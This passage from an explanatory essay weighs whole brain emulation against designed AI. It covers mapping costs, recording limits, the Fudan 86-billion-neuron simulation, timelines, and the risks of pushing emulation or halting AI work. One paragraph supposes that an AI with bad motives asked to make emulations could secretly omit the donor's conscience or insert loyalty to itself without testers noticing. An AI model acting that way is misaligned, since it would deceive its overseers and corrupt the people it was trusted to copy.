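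Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full map of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons could take 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them use ordinary light microscopes. They can also label neurons in distinct colours, and AI can check much of the tracing. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so a human map would cost about $120 billion at the same price per neuron, although the price would probably fall further.

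The problem of recording brain activity is harder to solve with money. Current optical methods can record about a million cells 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, which is 860,000 times as many. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that recordings of individual cells across a human brain will probably remain "permanently out of reach", for physical and ethical reasons.

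The report suggests learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, and applying those rules to larger brains. This has worked for at least one property, since a 2021 study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But a picture of a synapse may not show how it will change over the next month, and an emulation would have to reproduce those changes to learn as its donor did. Researchers may therefore have to fill many gaps with machine learning, which risks adding ability without the donor's character.

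In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. They ran the simulation for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which would take about ten hours. But they had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Their work shows that computers can handle a very simple model with the right number of neurons, but not that anyone is close to copying a person.

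Schons expects the first emulations of simple animals such as flies within years. He thinks many people alive today will live to see a human emulation, which he expects in the next few decades. He first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, but says the speed of AI development has made him less certain that it would.

### Which is likely to arrive first

Some AI researchers were sceptical of emulation well before the recent progress in AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. No respondent from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, though 46 per cent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

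Some supporters responded to faster AI progress by trying to speed up emulation. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* brought people together in Berkeley for this purpose. They hoped that faster work on emulation, or on devices that connect brains to computers, could still change which technology arrived first.

Getting emulation before designed AI looks much harder now. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could miss that target by more than 15 years and still have one before the mid-2040s, the 2026 memo's earliest date for a human emulation unless AI speeds up the research.

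Without some drastic change, then, a push for emulation probably has much less than a 5 per cent chance of overtaking AI. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent. With the earlier numbers, the push would do more harm than good on balance if its failure raised the risk from AI by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The spillover might be small enough to stay below that, since AI companies already have many other sources of ideas. But the benefit would also be very small, and the same money might do more good spent on mapping the deep circuits that interest Byrnes.

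AI could also speed up emulation: the 2026 memo suggests that a very capable AI could produce a human emulation in little more than a year. If so, emulated people might arrive before AI became far more capable than humans, and they could help with the most dangerous stage. But people would already have had to survive the AI that made the emulations, and they would be relying on it to copy the donor accurately. An AI with bad motives could leave out the donor's conscience or add loyalty to itself, and the testers might not notice.

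The remaining way for emulation to come first is a long halt in AI development. If governments stopped work on more capable AI for 30 years, emulation might have an even chance of arriving before AI work resumed. With the earlier values, the push would then lower the total risk to about 0.29, even if a failed push raised the risk from AI to 0.34.

A halt would also make the spillover more serious, because brain research would become one of the few remaining sources of new ideas for AI. One supporter of emulation thinks funding it would be the safest option once governments had banned other work on advanced AI. The opponent answers that emulation research is itself AI research and would gradually undermine the ban. Regulators would have to decide whether a laboratory with a working model of mouse cortex could publish it, and whether anyone could build a bigger one.
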